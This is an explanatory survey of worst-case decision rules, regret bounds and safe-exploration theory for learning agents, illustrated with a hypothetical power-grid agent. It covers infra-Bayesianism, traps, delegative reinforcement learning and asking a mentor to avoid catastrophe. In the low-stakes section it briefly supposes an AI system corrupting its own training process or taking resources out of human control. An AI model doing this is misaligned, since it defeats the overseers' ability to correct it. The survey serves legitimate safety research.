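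Abraham Wald introduced maximin into statistics but, according to Savage, never published a reason for the rule beyond saying that it might appeal to some people. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes a 1950 passage in which Wald calls the rule reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. Wald belonged to a school of statisticians who thought it meaningless, or at least illegitimate, to assign probabilities to hypotheses such as "this design is faulty". Without such probabilities, expected value can't be calculated, and a worst-case rule is a natural alternative.

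Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, partly as an interpretation of Wald's work. Wald considered it typical for the best available value to be 0 in every world. In such problems, a policy's regret is its value with the sign reversed, so minimax regret agrees with the worst-case value rule. The two rules can disagree only when the best available value is higher in some worlds than in others, as in the grid example.

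Savage defends minimax regret most strongly for cases where the largest regret is small. He imagines a challenger who insists that another policy is better. Savage can answer that the regret from his own choice can't exceed a small, known amount, whereas the regret from the challenger's might be far larger. Even if Savage's probabilities favor the challenger's policy, he may not trust them enough to act on them.

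In the grid example, the largest regret is 30, which is too high for this argument to be very convincing. But Savage adds that observations requiring few resources often make the largest regret small. One example is the test of the new design from the previous section, which uses 1 point. Testing first and installing the design only if it passes has a regret of 1 in both worlds, so minimax regret is the only one of the three rules that selects this option. Maximin rejects it because the test lowers the worst result from 40 to 39. Testing also lowers the expected value, because it uses 1 point but saves 40 points in only 1% of cases, an average of 0.4 points.

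Savage also shows how much accuracy a worst-case rule can lose. Statisticians normally estimate a proportion, such as the share of voters who support a proposal, using the proportion in their sample. A worst-case rule instead chooses the estimator whose maximum expected squared error is smallest. With 100,000 observations, this estimator's expected squared error is about 0.6% smaller than the sample proportion's if the true proportion is exactly one half, but about 55% larger if it is 0.8. It is more accurate only when the true proportion is within about 0.04 of one half, so someone would need a strong reason to expect a proportion in that range before using it.

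Savage later became more critical of worst-case rules. In a preface written in 1971, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. By then he thought that carefully studying which policies are worth considering leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities, and so to expected value.

### What the axioms rule out

Another way to compare the rules is to ask which general conditions, or axioms, each satisfies. The mathematician John Milnor did this in *Games Against Nature* (1951). Slightly earlier, the economist Leonid Hurwicz had used axioms from a discussion paper by Chernoff, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020).

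Milnor's axioms assume the decision-maker has no information about which world is more likely, so the relevant version of expected value is Laplace's, which weights all worlds equally. Under all three rules, a policy that is better in every world ranks higher, the labels of the worlds don't matter, and a random choice between two equally good policies ranks at least as high as either one. The rules differ on three other conditions.

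| Condition | Expected value with equal weights | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a policy never changes the ranking of the others | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding the same amount to every policy's value in one world changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Listing a world twice changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |

Rush shows how minimax regret fails the first condition. To see how maximin fails the second, suppose an insurer pays out 50 points if the design is faulty, whatever the agent does. The regrets don't change, but the lowest values become 50 for Overhaul, 70 for Tune and 40 for Leave alone, so maximin switches from Leave alone to Tune.

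Equal weights fail the third condition because the result depends on how finely the designers divide the worlds. With one sound and one faulty world, Overhaul and Tune both average 50. If the designers list hardware faults and software faults as separate worlds with the same values, Overhaul averages 33 and Tune 43. With four kinds of fault, Leave alone has the highest average. A designer with a real prior avoids this by dividing the 1% among the kinds of fault.

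No rule can satisfy every condition. Puppe and Schlag use a close variant of the second condition and assume that some of the same values are possible in every world. They prove that, given the third condition and the basic ones, maximin is the only rule that satisfies the first condition and a weak form of the second, and minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies the second and a weak form of the first. A rule that fully satisfied both would have to be both maximin and minimax regret, which are different rules.

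The axioms also show where maximin's extreme caution comes from. Suppose the designers split the faulty world into 99 worlds, one for each way the design might fail. Overhaul now scores 100 in one world and 0 in the other 99. If labels don't matter, a policy that scores 100 in any other single world and 0 elsewhere is just as good. Choosing at random among these 100 policies gives a value of 1 in every world, so the condition on random choices makes a guaranteed 1 at least as good as Overhaul. Dividing the faulty world more finely makes even a guaranteed 0.01 at least as good.

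Anyone who thinks the design is probably sound should reject the step about labels, because they don't consider the worlds interchangeable. Minimax regret avoids the conclusion in another way, because the argument adds 99 policies that are each the best in some world, and adding them changes the regrets.

Puppe and Schlag find a further gap in the case for maximin. If every possible value in the bad worlds is below every possible value in the good ones, Milnor's axioms no longer single out maximin, because they also allow a designer to ignore the bad worlds and apply maximin only to the good ones. A designer could therefore ignore the solar storm if it is bad enough.

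A later paper, *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011), uses the dependence on irrelevant options to identify ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that a person does not express as a single probability distribution. This works because someone who has a single distribution and minimizes average regret makes the same choices as someone who maximizes average value, so irrelevant options never affect those choices.

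### Taking the worst case over several priors

A designer may be unable to defend an exact probability but still know more than nothing. *Maxmin expected utility* is a rule for this situation. The designer lists all the priors they consider reasonable, calculates each policy's average under each prior, and judges the policy by the lowest of these averages. If C is the set of priors, the rule is

$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in C}\sum_w P(w)\,V(\pi,w)$$

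This criterion is the same as expected value when the set contains only one prior, and the same as maximin when it contains every possible prior. The table gives each policy's lowest average in the grid example for several ranges.

| Range for the chance of a fault | Overhaul | Tune | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% | 99 | 69.6 | 40 |
| 0.1% to 20% | 80 | 62 | 40 |
| 0.1% to 60% | 40 | 46 | 40 |
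| 0% to 100% | 0 | 30 | 40 |

The designers still have to choose the top of the range, but they don't need to know it exactly. A figure below 50% leads to Overhaul, one from 50% to 75% leads to Tune, and one above 75% leads to Leave alone.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colors. People can win $100 by guessing the color of a ball drawn from an urn, and many prefer to bet on the first urn whichever color they have to bet on. No single prior fits this preference, because it would have to make black and red each less than 50% likely in the second urn. Someone who considers a range of mixes and judges each bet by the worst mix for that bet would have this preference.

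Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if they use such a set of priors. Most of the conditions are standard, such as consistent preferences, but two distinctive ones concern mixtures. One is that someone who is indifferent between two policies must find a random choice between them at least as good as either. With the second urn, for example, a person who tosses a fair coin to choose a color has a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix, which removes the uncertainty about the odds. The other condition is that mixing each of two policies with the same guaranteed result never reverses a preference between them. The usual axiom behind expected value requires this for mixtures with any policy, which rules out a preference for hedging.

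Adding Rush doesn't change how this rule ranks the other policies, but Rush itself may rank first. If the chance of a fault is at most 20%, Rush has a lowest average of 86, compared with 80 for Overhaul.

Learning is harder with a set of priors. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, point out that an agent may fail to learn properly if it updates each prior separately. Suppose one prior in the set assigns probability 1 to the design being faulty. No number of imperfect tests will change that probability, so the agent may leave the grid alone forever. They propose giving each prior a weight for its importance and minimizing the largest weighted regret.

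The model that connects the data to the worlds may also be wrong. *You've Got to Be Efficient* (Adusumilli, 2026) allows for both this error and uncertainty about the prior. The resulting worst-case rule uses the least favorable prior and counts large losses more than proportionally.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alex Appel built infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, on a related idea. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that the theory addresses problems that arise when an agent does not or cannot consider the true environment possible at the start. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a list of complete descriptions of the world and gives each a probability. But a real agent can't simulate all of its surroundings, and this is harder when those surroundings include other agents. Kosoy points out that if Alice and Bob simulate each other, Alice ends up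 in an infinite loop.

In infra-Bayesianism a hypothesis can be incomplete. It describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. Formally it is a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions, where convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* mentions that the full theory generalizes these sets further. The agent has an ordinary prior over its hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one:

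$$\max_\pi \sum_h P(h)\,\min_{Q\in h}\sum_w Q(w)\,V(\pi,w)$$

Here h is a hypothesis and Q is one of the probability distributions it allows. Suppose the grid agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that the chance of a fault is at most 20% and that it is at most 60%. Overhaul gets (80 + 40)/2 = 60, Tune gets (62 + 46)/2 = 54 and Leave alone gets 40, so the agent picks Overhaul. If it had taken the worst case over both hypotheses together, it would have picked Tune.

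*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes a class of hypotheses with which an agent may need to predict very little. In each situation, each hypothesis recommends one action. It sets a minimum for the expected reward from that action plus a score for the next state, and places no limits on what happens after any other action. The grid agent could believe that tuning a substation will meet this minimum without predicting what an overhaul would do.

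The theory also has its own form of regret, which *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* calls infra-regret. For a given hypothesis, it is the highest worst-case value any policy can achieve, minus the worst-case value of the agent's policy. If the chance of a fault is at most 20%, Overhaul guarantees an average of 80 and Tune 62, so Tune has an infra-regret of 18. Infra-regret therefore compares the agent's policy with the best guarantee available to someone who knows the hypothesis but not which world is real.

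### Are worst-case rules too timid?

Critics of worst-case rules object that some terrible outcome is nearly always possible, and that nobody can live by planning for it. The objection is fair against maximin when there are many possible worlds and every policy does terribly in one of them. It is much weaker against minimax regret, which ignores disasters the agent can't do anything about.

Maximin doesn't always favor inaction either. Suppose the grid's existing software might soon fail, in which case Leave alone would score 5 and the other two policies would each score 60. The lowest values are then 0 for Overhaul, 30 for Tune and 5 for Leave alone, so maximin picks Tune. Leave alone wins in the original example because the designers assumed the existing grid would keep working.

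Infra-Bayesians reply that their agents assume the worst only about what their hypotheses leave open. For example, if an agent comes to believe a hypothesis that puts the chance of a solar storm this year below 1%, it gives the storm at most 1% of the weight in its calculation, however bad the storm would be. A critic can answer that the world may follow helpful laws that the agent hasn't discovered, and that until the agent discovers them, it will guard against things that can't happen.

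How much the agent loses by guarding against the worst cases depends on how it can learn. If it can test the new design on a spare substation, it may soon be able to rule out those cases and stop guarding against them. If it can only find out whether the design is faulty by installing it across the whole grid, it has to take the risk before it can learn anything.

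## Checking whether mistakes can be repaired

An agent that acts every day can learn from the results, and researchers have proved that some learning methods eventually do almost as well as the best available policy. Plaut and colleagues point out that nearly all of these proofs assume, whether stated or not, that the agent can recover from any mistake. Without that assumption, no agent can guarantee low regret unless it gets help or starts with the right knowledge. Researchers also use weaker standards, but an agent can meet some of these even when its actions end in disaster.

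### Regret over many steps

To measure how well an agent learns, theorists add up its regret over T steps. If the benchmark earns $r^*_t$ at step t and the agent earns $r_t$, the agent's *cumulative regret* is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r^*_t-r_t\right)$$

Regret is *sublinear* if $R_T/T$ goes to zero as T grows, which is the "no-regret" standard from the first section.

The standard example of an algorithm with sublinear regret is Hedge. Suppose the grid agent has ten maintenance policies to choose from, each of which loses between 0 and 1 point a day. For each policy, the agent keeps a running total L of what it would have lost by using that policy every day so far. Every morning it picks a policy at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-\eta L}$, which favors policies with lower totals. Every evening it finds out what all ten would have lost that day and updates the totals. The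 benchmark is the single policy with the lowest total at the end.

The number η is the learning rate, which sets how strongly the agent reacts to past losses. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, give a short proof that with N policies, Hedge's expected regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

If η is low, the agent is slow to drop poor policies and the first term is large. If η is high, the agent overreacts to a few bad days and the second term is large. The best compromise makes the two terms equal, which gives

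$$R_T\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\ln N}$$

For 10 policies and 10,000 days, η is about 0.043 and the bound is about 107 points. That is roughly 0.01 points a day, or 1% of the most the agent could lose.

The random choice matters because a simpler agent that always uses the policy with the lowest total loss so far can do badly. De Rooij and colleagues give an example with two policies. One loses ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while the other loses 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. After the first day, the simpler agent always switches to a policy just before that policy loses a point. Over 10,000 days it loses almost 10,000 points, while either policy alone would have lost about 5,000. Hedge's regret in the same case is at most 59.

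In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better than Hedge. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains why with an example in which coin tosses determine the losses. Every algorithm then loses half a point a day on average, but one policy will end up with a lower loss by luck, and regret compares the agent with that policy. When there are many policies and many days, the expected regret comes close to Hedge's bound. Some of an agent's regret may therefore be unavoidable bad luck.

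### Why the agent has to try things

To use Hedge, an agent must learn each day what every policy would have lost. An investor can do this because all stock prices are public, but a doctor can't, because a patient's response to one treatment doesn't show how the others would have worked. Like the doctor, the grid agent usually learns only the result of the option it chose.

A version of Hedge called EXP3 deals with this by estimating the missing losses. The agent divides the loss it observes by its probability of picking that policy, and records zero for the other policies. If it picks a policy one day in ten, each loss it observes from that policy counts ten times, which makes the totals right on average. Seldin proves a regret bound of √(2NT ln N) for EXP3 with N policies over T days. For 10 policies and 10,000 days, this is about 679 points, compared with 107 when the agent sees every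 policy's loss.

The agent now has to use a policy, possibly many times, to learn anything about it. Seldin analyzes a simple method for two options, which tries both equally often and then settles on the one that did better. If their average payoffs differ by 0.1 and there are 10,000 rounds, the best plan under this analysis is to try each option about 920 times. The agent loses about 92 points by testing the worse option, compared with the 1,000 it would lose by using that option in every round.

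This calculation works because the agent loses at most 1 point in a bad round, and because its choice today doesn't affect what any option will yield tomorrow. If one of the options can destroy the grid, the agent may do so on the first of its 920 tries and be unable to continue.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues call a problem like Kosoy's example of actions A and B "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

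Suppose Heaven gives 1 point per step and Hell gives 0. The agent picks the first action with some probability p. If the first action leads to Hell, the agent's expected regret over T steps is pT. If the second one does, it is (1 − p)T. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Over 10,000 steps, every agent has an expected regret of at least 5,000 points in at least one of the two worlds. A cleverer algorithm can't help, because the agent has nothing to learn from before the choice and no way to change the result afterward.

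A safe third option doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the values in the grid table are daily, an overhaul is permanent, and only an overhaul reveals whether the design is faulty. The agent can keep tuning the system or leaving it alone, but if the design is sound, it loses at least 30 points each day it waits. If it eventually overhauls the grid and the design is faulty, it loses 40 points on every day that follows. However long the agent runs, its average regret will be at least 20 points a day in at least one of the two worlds. The best random mixture achieved the same 20 when the agent chose only once, so more experience doesn't improve the result.

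Hell is a *trap*, a situation that the agent cannot leave and in which it can no longer perform well. When an untried action might lead either to a trap or to something much better, neither taking it nor ignoring it is safe. Researchers therefore need an extra assumption to prove that regret is low.

### Resets and worlds without traps

A common assumption is that somebody regularly returns the agent to its starting point, so a mistake can spoil only the current round. The grid agent could train this way in a simulator, where a grid it wrecks one night is restored the next morning. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, objects that such training is no use for flying an expensive spaceship or performing surgery if the simulator leaves out some of the intricacies of the physical world.

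Other researchers assume that the world contains no traps, so that the agent can get from any state to any other. How long this takes then affects how much the agent loses. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, cite a lower limit on worst-case regret that grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{D\,S\,A\,T}$$

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and D the *diameter*, roughly the time the agent needs to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. If the longest repair takes 100 days instead of one, the limit is ten times as high. If some damage is permanent, D is infinite. Leike and colleagues prove that a form of Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in a very broad class of worlds, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes, and they call this assumption unavoidable.

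Researchers often get useful results from false simplifying assumptions, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that assuming every mistake can be repaired is riskier. An algorithm designed for noise that follows a bell curve often does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape, but one designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because its designers assumed such failures couldn't happen.

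### Judging the agent from where it has ended up

A less obvious option is to compare the agent with the best policy from its current position instead of from the start. An agent already in Hell then counts as successful.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows how far apart the two benchmarks can be. In its example, if the agent takes a certain action in the first round, it loses 1 point in every later round whatever it does. Otherwise it loses nothing. Regret is usually defined as what the agent would have saved in each round by acting differently in that round alone, which here is always zero. The paper proposes *policy regret*, which compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost by following another course from the beginning. If the agent takes the harmful action with probability ½, its policy regret over 10,000 rounds is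 about 5,000, as in Heaven or Hell.

They also point out that an agent can lower its ordinary regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose one action always makes every option lose 1 point in the next round. An agent that keeps taking this action does terribly, but its measured regret stops growing because any other choice at that moment would also do terribly.

Policy regret can be sublinear if the effects of each action wear off. Arora and colleagues assume that losses depend only on the current action and the m before it, and have the agent repeat each action for a batch of rounds before judging it. After the first m rounds of a batch, the losses depend only on the action being repeated. For an agent choosing among a fixed set of actions, policy regret then grows with $T^{2/3}$, which is faster than the √T of Hedge and EXP3, but average regret per round still goes to zero. If an action's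 effects can last forever, no method can guarantee sublinear policy regret.

### Agents that must eventually try everything

*Asymptotic optimality* is a standard that also judges the agent from its current position. If $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step t, an agent with policy π is asymptotically optimal when

$$V^*(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\to 0$$

in every world under consideration. Here V is the value of future rewards from that point on, and V\* is the highest such value any policy could get. The standard sets no deadline and forgives all earlier mistakes, so it is much weaker than sublinear regret measured from the start. Cohen and colleagues prove that it is still dangerous to require.

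The proof concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal in every world a computer program could describe. Suppose such an agent gives up on some sequence of commands after trying it 50 times. One of these worlds behaves exactly like the real one so far, but in it the 51st try brings maximum reward forever. The agent's observations can't rule this world out. If the agent never makes the 51st try, it falls short of the best policy in that world forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. The same argument applies after any number of tries, so the agent must try everything it can do, in every kind of situation that keeps coming up, infinitely often.

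Some of the agent's actions may be fatal. If a sequence of commands has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. They regard incapacitation as a serious loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world, though not for a program that only plays chess. The theorem covers any event, including the destruction of the power grid, so either the event happens or the agent loses the ability to cause it.

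The theorem assumes that the agent isn't already going to receive nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent in that position could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far would try everything even without this assumption. The more important condition is that the guarantee covers every computable world. Designers who are willing to rule out worlds in which destroying the grid leads to paradise don't need an agent that tests for them. The theorem also sets no time limit, so the disaster might come after a very long time.

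An agent that maximizes expected value doesn't have to try everything. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of ½, while a risky one may give 0 at first and switch to 1 at some unknown time. The agent assigns a 50% chance to the risky action never giving a reward, and it weights each step's reward 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. At the start, trying the risky action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the risky action will never give a reward. Another try would then have an expected value of less than 0.46, so the agent stops.

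Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given their theorem. One of them uses an example from his childhood to show why asymptotic optimality is too much to ask. He wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but finding out would have been too dangerous. But an agent that stops exploring never corrects the errors in its prior that exploration would have revealed. Leike and colleagues report that a bad enough prior can make a Bayesian agent stick to almost any policy that earns some reward, even a poor one. Designers whose agent has to learn alone must choose between an agent that eventually tests even the beliefs that are most dangerous to test and one that may never correct its initial beliefs.

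### When no single decision matters much

The assumption that mistakes can be repaired is close to true for some uses of AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

Christiano argues that designers in this situation don't need to anticipate difficult cases. The system may behave badly for a while when it meets unfamiliar cases, but its behavior improves once the designers add those cases to the training data and retrain it. Each bad decision does little harm, so the total harm during this adjustment is small. The designers still have to find a good objective to train on, and Christiano proposed the low-stakes case mainly as a way to study that problem separately.

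The formal goal is for the system's total value over T decisions to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than an amount proportional to

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

Here ρ is the largest loss that any one decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before its designers can retrain it on the results. If ρ is 1 point, k is 10 and T is 10,000, then ignoring the constant of proportionality, this comes to 1,000 points, or 0.1 per decision.

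Christiano measures the loss from a decision by comparing two futures that differ in that decision and in which the system behaves well from then on. So ρ includes all the lasting consequences of a mistake, and an agent in Hell doesn't count as successful. The argument breaks down when those consequences are too large. If a faulty overhaul loses 40 points on every later day, one decision can lose 400,000 points over 10,000 days, and the bound is then far larger than everything at stake.

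The argument also fails if k is too large. An agent that runs a thousand substations can install the same faulty update in all of them overnight. Each decision may be minor, but the agent makes them all before the designers can see the result of the first and correct it. In the extreme case, an AI system quickly corrupts its own training process or takes resources out of human control, and retraining no longer works. Christiano's definition explicitly excludes such cases.

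Even when the assumption holds, retraining only moves the system toward the objective its designers chose. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI could still do great harm there if people couldn't understand the combined effect of those steps.

The mathematical support is also incomplete. Developers train neural networks by repeatedly making small adjustments that reduce the system's errors. The proof of the √T bound for this method requires a bowl-shaped error function, which neural networks don't have. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them in practice, relative to the best system that such training can find, but the argument is informal.

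Designers can sometimes turn a high-stakes decision into a series of low-stakes ones. The grid's owners could have the agent install the new design at one substation, keep the old software ready and wait a month before continuing. This works for faults that show up at a single substation. If a fault appears only when the whole grid runs the new design, the owners will still discover it too late.

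### Asking an advisor

When experiments are too dangerous, the agent must learn some other way. Kosoy points out that people already know enough to avoid the traps in any task they can do. Much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, so she has the agent learn it by watching a person. Her earlier regret bound for environments where some mistakes are permanent uses this method, called *delegative reinforcement learning*.

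In each round, the agent either acts or hands the decision to a human advisor and observes what the advisor does. The proof requires that, in every state, the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap and takes the best long-run action with probability greater than some minimum ε. The advisor can otherwise be mediocre. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it.

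The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, it picks a hypothesis by Thompson sampling and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before every action, it checks the other hypotheses it hasn't dropped. If they all imply that the advisor might take this action in this state, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If even one implies that the advisor would never take it, the agent delegates. After each round, the agent updates its beliefs and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

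Kosoy states the bound using discounting. If each step counts γ times as much as the step before, the agent in effect plans over a horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.9999 means a horizon of 10,000. Total regret then grows as $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations as $H^{1/4}$. If we leave out the constants, a horizon of 10,000 gives a regret of 1,000 points, or 0.1 per step, and 10 delegations. A horizon of 100 million gives 0.01 per step and 100 delegations. She measures regret from the start, so if an agent enters a trap early, everything it loses there counts towards its regret.

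The constants are large, however. The bound on regret per step is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{N^6\,\ln N\,\left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}+A\right)(\tau+1)}{H}\right)^{1/4}$$

where A is the number of actions and τ measures how costly a non-fatal error can be. Take 10 hypotheses, 3 actions and an advisor who has a 10% chance of acting optimally. Even if τ is zero and the remaining constant is 1, the horizon has to exceed about 30 million steps before the bound drops below 1 point per step, which is the most the agent could lose anyway. The result proves that learning without falling into traps is possible, but it isn't a usable guarantee for a real system.

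It also covers only worlds with a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues object that a real agent never meets exactly the same state twice, and they extend asking for help to infinitely many states by assuming that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that can learn in any computable world and defers to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. In a simple simulated world with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

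An advisor who acts safely alone may not act safely when taking over from an agent. Suppose the agent is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and hands control to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy has suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning and that the agent learn to do the same, so that whoever takes over can follow the plan. The agent would then avoid building a reactor without explaining it in the diary, because the advisor would never do that. This helps only if the diary is honest and the advisor can understand it.

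An alternative is to let the agent act and have a person block anything dangerous. Cohen and colleagues prefer this where the person can recognize the danger in time. In complicated settings, they expect people to often miss the danger in an unfamiliar plan, even though those people would never have carried it out themselves. Learning from what people do avoids this problem.

The advisor must avoid traps but sometimes act optimally, and this can require knowledge that no available advisor has. In Heaven or Hell, an advisor who meets this requirement always picks Heaven, so a single delegation solves the problem. In the grid example, an engineer who meets it must sometimes install the new design if it is sound and never install it if it is faulty, so the engineer has to know whether it is faulty. The designers think there is a 1% chance of a fault but don't know, so none of them qualifies.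 Unless they can find a safe test, they have to decide whether a 1% chance is small enough to accept.

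## Setting a limit on the probability of catastrophe

Designers who cannot safely test a new design can still set a limit on the probability of catastrophe and reject any policy that exceeds it. They also have to decide what the limit applies to, because a risk that is small for one action can become very large over a million actions.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

Suppose the grid agent takes a million actions and 1,000 of them are mistakes, an error rate of 0.1%. If each mistake has an independent 1% chance of destroying the grid, the chance that the grid survives them all is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. Even a no-regret agent can be this likely to destroy the grid, because its total number of mistakes can keep growing while its error rate falls.

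That is why Plaut and colleagues multiply the payoffs in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Let $\mu_t$ be the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that it has avoided it so far, and let $\mu^m_t$ be the chance if it did what the mentor would do in the same situation. Regret is then

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu^m_t-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

If the mentor's choices would give a 99% chance of getting through the whole run and the agent's give 96%, the regret is 0.03. The chances at different steps don't have to be independent, because each is conditional on the earlier steps having gone well.

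The goal is *subconstant* regret, which means that total regret, and not just the average per step, goes to zero as T, the planned length of the run, grows. A longer run gives the agent more opportunities to fail, but the agent knows T from the start, so it can be more careful from the first step if it expects to run for a million steps than if it expects to run for a thousand. The risk still accumulates within any single run.

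The guarantee is still limited by how safe the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI at all when there is no mentor whose actions are almost always safe.

### Why asking for help is not enough

In this model, the agent can ask the mentor at any step and learn what the mentor would do. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The agent should also become self-sufficient, so the number of questions has to grow more slowly than T.

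Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve this in general. For any algorithm that asks so few questions, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. In some cases, then, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, which could represent the load on the grid. The range is split into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, while the other is slightly dangerous in the middle and harmless at the edges. Since both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without a sudden jump in risk, so the agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another. If there are many more sections than questions, it has to guess in most of them, and it guesses wrong about half the time.

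In one example, an agent has a million steps, 1,000 questions and about 32,000 sections, and the risk of the wrong action rises by one percentage point for every 0.01 of distance from the edge. Each wrong guess then carries an average risk of about 1 in 126,000, but the agent makes almost 500,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 2%. With 100 million steps, 10,000 questions and a million sections, the chance is about four in a million. The number of sections has to be chosen carefully, because narrower sections make each mistake less dangerous. With as many sections as steps, even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

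### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

An agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a fairly simple class. For example, "tune the system whenever the load is above some level" describes a class with one policy for each level. The class in the impossibility proof allows any choice of action in every section, so it becomes harder to learn as the number of sections grows.

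One standard measure of this difficulty is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. For the load example it is 1, because no policy in the class tunes at a low load but not at a higher one. Plaut and colleagues require a finite VC dimension and situations that are not too concentrated in any small region. They instead require a finite *Littlestone dimension* if an adversary can choose the exact situations, a stricter condition that even the load example fails.

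They also assume *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where L limits how quickly the risk can rise with distance. If an engineer safely tuned a substation at 70% load, tuning it at 71% should be almost as safe. This can fail if some component breaks at exactly 70.5%, unless the measure of similarity takes that into account. Local generalization also holds in the impossibility proof, so it is not enough without a simple class of policies. A simple class is not enough without local generalization either.

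The algorithm has a tolerance ε, and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. It works as follows.

1. Before starting, the agent draws up a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class.
2. At each step it asks the mentor with a fixed probability, and gives less weight to the policies that would have acted differently. Otherwise it picks a policy at random according to these weights, as in Hedge.
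3. Before acting, it looks for an earlier situation within a distance of $\varepsilon^{1/n}$ in which the mentor took the action that it is about to take. If there is none, it asks the mentor.

Hedge keeps the number of mistakes to roughly Tε. The check for similar situations limits the risk of each mistake to $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$, because the agent only does what the mentor did somewhere nearby. The total risk is the product of these two figures. With the best choice of ε, regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

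$$R_T\sim T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}},\qquad \text{questions}\sim T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}$$

If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million steps in one dimension allow about 100 mistakes, each with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The regret is 0.01, and the agent asks about 100,000 questions. In ten dimensions the agent makes only about two mistakes, but the nearest familiar situation may be so far away that each mistake has a 27% chance of causing a catastrophe. The regret is then about 0.52, and the agent asks about 720,000 questions. Reducing the regret to 0.01 in ten dimensions would take $10^{42}$ steps.

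The full bound is even weaker because it includes a factor of log T, which is about 14 for a million steps. This factor alone raises 0.01 to 0.14 and makes the ten-dimensional bound meaningless, since regret can never be more than 1. With ε at 0.0001, as in the one-dimensional example, the list may also need 410,000 policies for a VC dimension of 1 and over $10^{56}$ for a VC dimension of 10.

### Earning reward as well

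An agent usually has to do something useful as well as avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to agents that earn rewards and whose actions can permanently change what happens next. They measure regret against the mentor from the start, so the regret includes everything the agent loses by entering a trap.

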